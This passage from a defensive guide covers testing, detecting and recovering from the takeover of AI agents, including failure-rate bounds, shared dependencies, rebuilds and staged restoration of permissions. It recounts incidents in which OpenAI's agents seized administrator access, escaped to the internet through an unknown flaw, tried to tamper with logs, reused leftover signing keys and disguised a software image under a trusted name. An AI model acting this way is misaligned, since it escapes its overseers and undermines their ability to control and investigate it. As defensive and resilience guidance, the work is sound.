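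Testers can do much of the rehearsal on a copy of the system. Eykholt and colleagues explain that IBM's testers attacked one of their two commercial agents in an isolated pre-production environment to avoid disrupting the live service. *Assessing DoD Mission Resilience* (Standard, 2025) gives a longer example, a test plan for a fictional system that manages emergency vehicles. The plan calls for a physically separate network that mirrors the real one, where testers can simulate break-ins, corrupted data and a malicious software update. A copy also makes it practical to run hundreds of trials, which would take months with a real drone.

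Some of the analysis can be done on paper. Van hamme and colleagues start with what the owner could lose and work back to how an attacker could cause that loss. For an imaginary booking business, they estimated that giving the agent read-only access to the database would lower the risk score for corrupted records from 6 to 3.

But a simulation includes only the connections its builders know about. It can't show whether the night guard will notice the drone, whether the bank will refuse a payment or how long the motors take to stop. The owner should therefore simulate dangerous conditions and repeated attacks, and save live tests for people, outside services and physical stopping. The works can test a relief valve on a bench and the safety controller during a planned shutdown, without overfilling a tank in use.

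### Four results to record

The referee should record four results, with every time measured from the first hostile action. The examples here are invented:

| Result | What it measures | Office agent | Inspection drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable harm | The worst damage before the complete stop | $5,000 stolen and 1,100 actions taken | Flew to the fence but not past it |
| Time to detection | Until someone or something recognises the takeover | 30 minutes | 30 seconds |
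| Time to a complete stop | Until no copy, credential or motor responds to the testers | 55 minutes | 70 seconds |
| Time to trusted operation | Until the system has passed its checks and regained its full authority | 8 weeks | 3 days |

An alarm counts as detection only if staff understand it. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to the package store on 26 June, but responders didn't recognise the compromise until 5 July, nine days later.

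A system can also be back in service before it can be trusted. OpenAI had a rebuilt store online less than six hours after opening a security incident on 5 July, but about 47 hours after that, agents used the store to reach the internet again.

Owners should set targets before the exercise. Standard's fictional system has to switch to a limited mode within 60 seconds of detecting a compromise and keep reporting vehicles' locations with a delay of at most 10 seconds. It must also try to restore full service within 15 minutes, but the 15 minutes start only when someone has dealt with the compromise. A system could be out of action for weeks and still meet that target, so the owner also needs a target for the whole outage.

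A rule for uncertain cases can help staff stop a system sooner. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An exercise can test whether staff follow this rule.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get past a control, and none succeeds. If the control's true failure rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 1%. The *95% upper bound* on the failure rate is therefore about 1%. If the true rate were any higher, the testers would have had a better than 95% chance of getting past the control at least once. When no attempt succeeds, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate of the bound.

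The true rate may be much lower than 1%, but the test can't show that. If the company's agents faced the same kind of attack in 10,000 tasks a day, a 1% rate would mean 100 failures a day. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the testers would need about 30,000 clean trials. The trials also have to be independent, because the owner would learn little more from sending the same email 300 times than from sending it a few times.

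The bound assumes that future attacks will resemble those in the test, so it doesn't hold against an attacker who changes method. Suppose one in every 200 possible methods always works. Testers who tried 300 methods at random would have a 22% chance of missing all the ones that work. An attacker who found one could keep using it, and the control would fail every time.

OpenAI's rebuilt package store blocked three early attempts to reach outside addresses on 6 July. Two days later, agents got out through a different, previously unknown flaw. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but its staff had already studied this attack, so it is weaker evidence that the monitoring would catch the next one.

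### Controls that fail together

An owner with two controls can multiply their failure rates only when the failures are unrelated. In that case, if a payment check and an alarm each miss 1% of attacks, both will miss the same attack one time in 10,000.

The calculation is wrong if the controls share a dependency, such as a login server. Suppose an attacker disables that server in 0.5% of attacks, and this accounts for half of each control's failures. Both controls then fail together in at least 0.5% of attacks, which is 50 times the rate the owner expected.

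The other organisation in CISA's 2026 exercises, a government body, had a shared dependency of this kind. Its security staff used computers and email accounts that the testers had compromised. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the testers read the staff's email and captured their keystrokes to check whether anyone had noticed the attack, but nobody had. If staff had noticed and planned their response by email, the testers could have read the plan.

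The water utility's defences worked better at the gateway to the industrial control network. The testers reached the gateway, but their program couldn't run there because it had no outbound internet access. Security staff then quarantined the gateway, but the network limit would have stopped the program even if they hadn't responded.

The owner can find shared dependencies by listing what each control needs, such as power, a network, a login service, a clock or a particular person. The exercise should then remove each shared item in turn, or give the testers control of it. If the office agent's payment alarms, approval requests and shutdown orders all travel through the mailbox it controls, one takeover can defeat all three.

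### Preserve evidence and replace credentials

Once the system has stopped, staff should copy the evidence before they clean anything. For the office agent, this means its disk, its memory and the messages it read, along with the records held by the bank and the mail server. The outside records are especially important because an agent may tamper with logs. An investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that OpenAI's agents had tried to do this.

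Collecting evidence shouldn't delay stopping the system. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the US standards agency, acknowledges that investigators may want to watch an attacker for longer, but warns that the attacker could use the delay to compromise other systems.

AI can speed up the investigation. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says AI agents helped analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then used an open-weight model on its own computers, and advises other companies to have one ready. The office should give any such model read-only access and no other tools, since the logs may include the email that hijacked the agent.

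Staff should cancel every credential the system could read, even if the logs don't show that the hijacker used it. They should issue replacements only to the rebuilt system, because a hijacker who still controls the old machine could copy them. Hugging Face replaced the credentials it knew were affected, then began replacing others as a precaution.

Signing keys need particular care because anyone who has one can create new credentials. On 19 July, OpenAI agents in a separate test found key material that earlier agents had left in the package store's cache. They used it to give themselves administrator access again. Removing the earlier agents' accounts would not have prevented this.

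### Rebuild from a known good copy

A known good copy has to date from before the takeover, which may be well before the first alarm. If a hijacker had control for nine days, as OpenAI's agents did before anyone recognised the compromise, the previous night's backup could contain the hijacker's changes. NIST recommends checking backups for signs of compromise before using them.

Staff can verify the copy by calculating its cryptographic fingerprint and comparing it with one they stored elsewhere before the incident. Checking the copy's name is not enough. In July, an OpenAI agent made the package store save a software image the agent controlled under the name of a trusted one. OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload ran it, but a rebuild that fetched the image by name could have installed the agent's version.

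Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*. Staff had trouble telling rootkits (malware that hides deep in a computer) from harmless test code the agents had scattered around, so when in doubt, they rebuilt the machine. This was expensive, but they didn't have to identify every suspicious file correctly.

Some equipment can't be trusted even after its software is reinstalled. Attackers can overwrite firmware, as they did in Ukraine, and NIST says the hardware may need replacing after a highly sophisticated attack. A clean copy of the software may also contain the flaw that let the attacker in, so NIST recommends fixing the cause before the system goes back into use.

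### Check memory, shared documents and other machines

A rebuilt AI agent may read the same hostile instructions again, so the safest approach is to discard its memory, including any saved links. If the office needs a fact from that memory, such as a supplier's preferred delivery day, an employee can check it and enter it again.

Restarting the agent may not clear its files, as IBM's testers found. Staff should also review everything the agent could write to, including shared folders and the supplier register. They can compare the register's account numbers with signed contracts, and the drone's stored routes with an approved map.

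Responders then have to extend the search to other systems that trusted the hijacked one. NIST warns that if they skip this step, the attack may continue elsewhere indefinitely. Responders at the office have to check all fifty copies of the agent and anyone who acted on its messages, while those dealing with the drone have to check the operator's console and the charging dock.

OpenAI's clean-up shows how much responders can have to find. In the first hours of 20 July, they removed 22 administrator accounts that OpenAI's models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. By 23 July, OpenAI had reportedly shut down all work involving the main family of models, but it later found another version and shut that down on 29 July, ten days after the alert that led to the investigation.

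### Return authority in stages

The office agent shouldn't get all its permissions back on the day it restarts. Its owner could restore them like this:

| Stage | What the agent may do | What has to happen before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read copies of old mail in a sealed test environment | The testers' original attack and new variations cause no harm |
| 2 | Read new mail and write drafts | Staff can explain every action for a week |
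| 3 | Prepare payments for staff to release | Staff find no wrong payee or amount for two weeks |
| 4 | Pay existing suppliers, up to $500 a day | Bank statements match approved invoices for a month |
| 5 | Pay existing suppliers, up to the usual $5,000 a day | Regular exercises continue |

Each stage's permissions should expire unless a supervisor renews them, and any unexplained action should return the agent to the first stage. OpenAI restores work case by case, and even its lower-risk cybersecurity evaluations did not restart automatically.

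The waiting periods give only limited evidence that the agent is safe. If it makes 30 payments a day, a working week with no bad payments covers 150 payments, so the true rate of bad payments could still be as high as about 2%, assuming the payments are independent. A hijacker who has left hidden instructions may also wait until the agent regains its full authority. The bank should therefore keep the $5,000 cap after the last stage.
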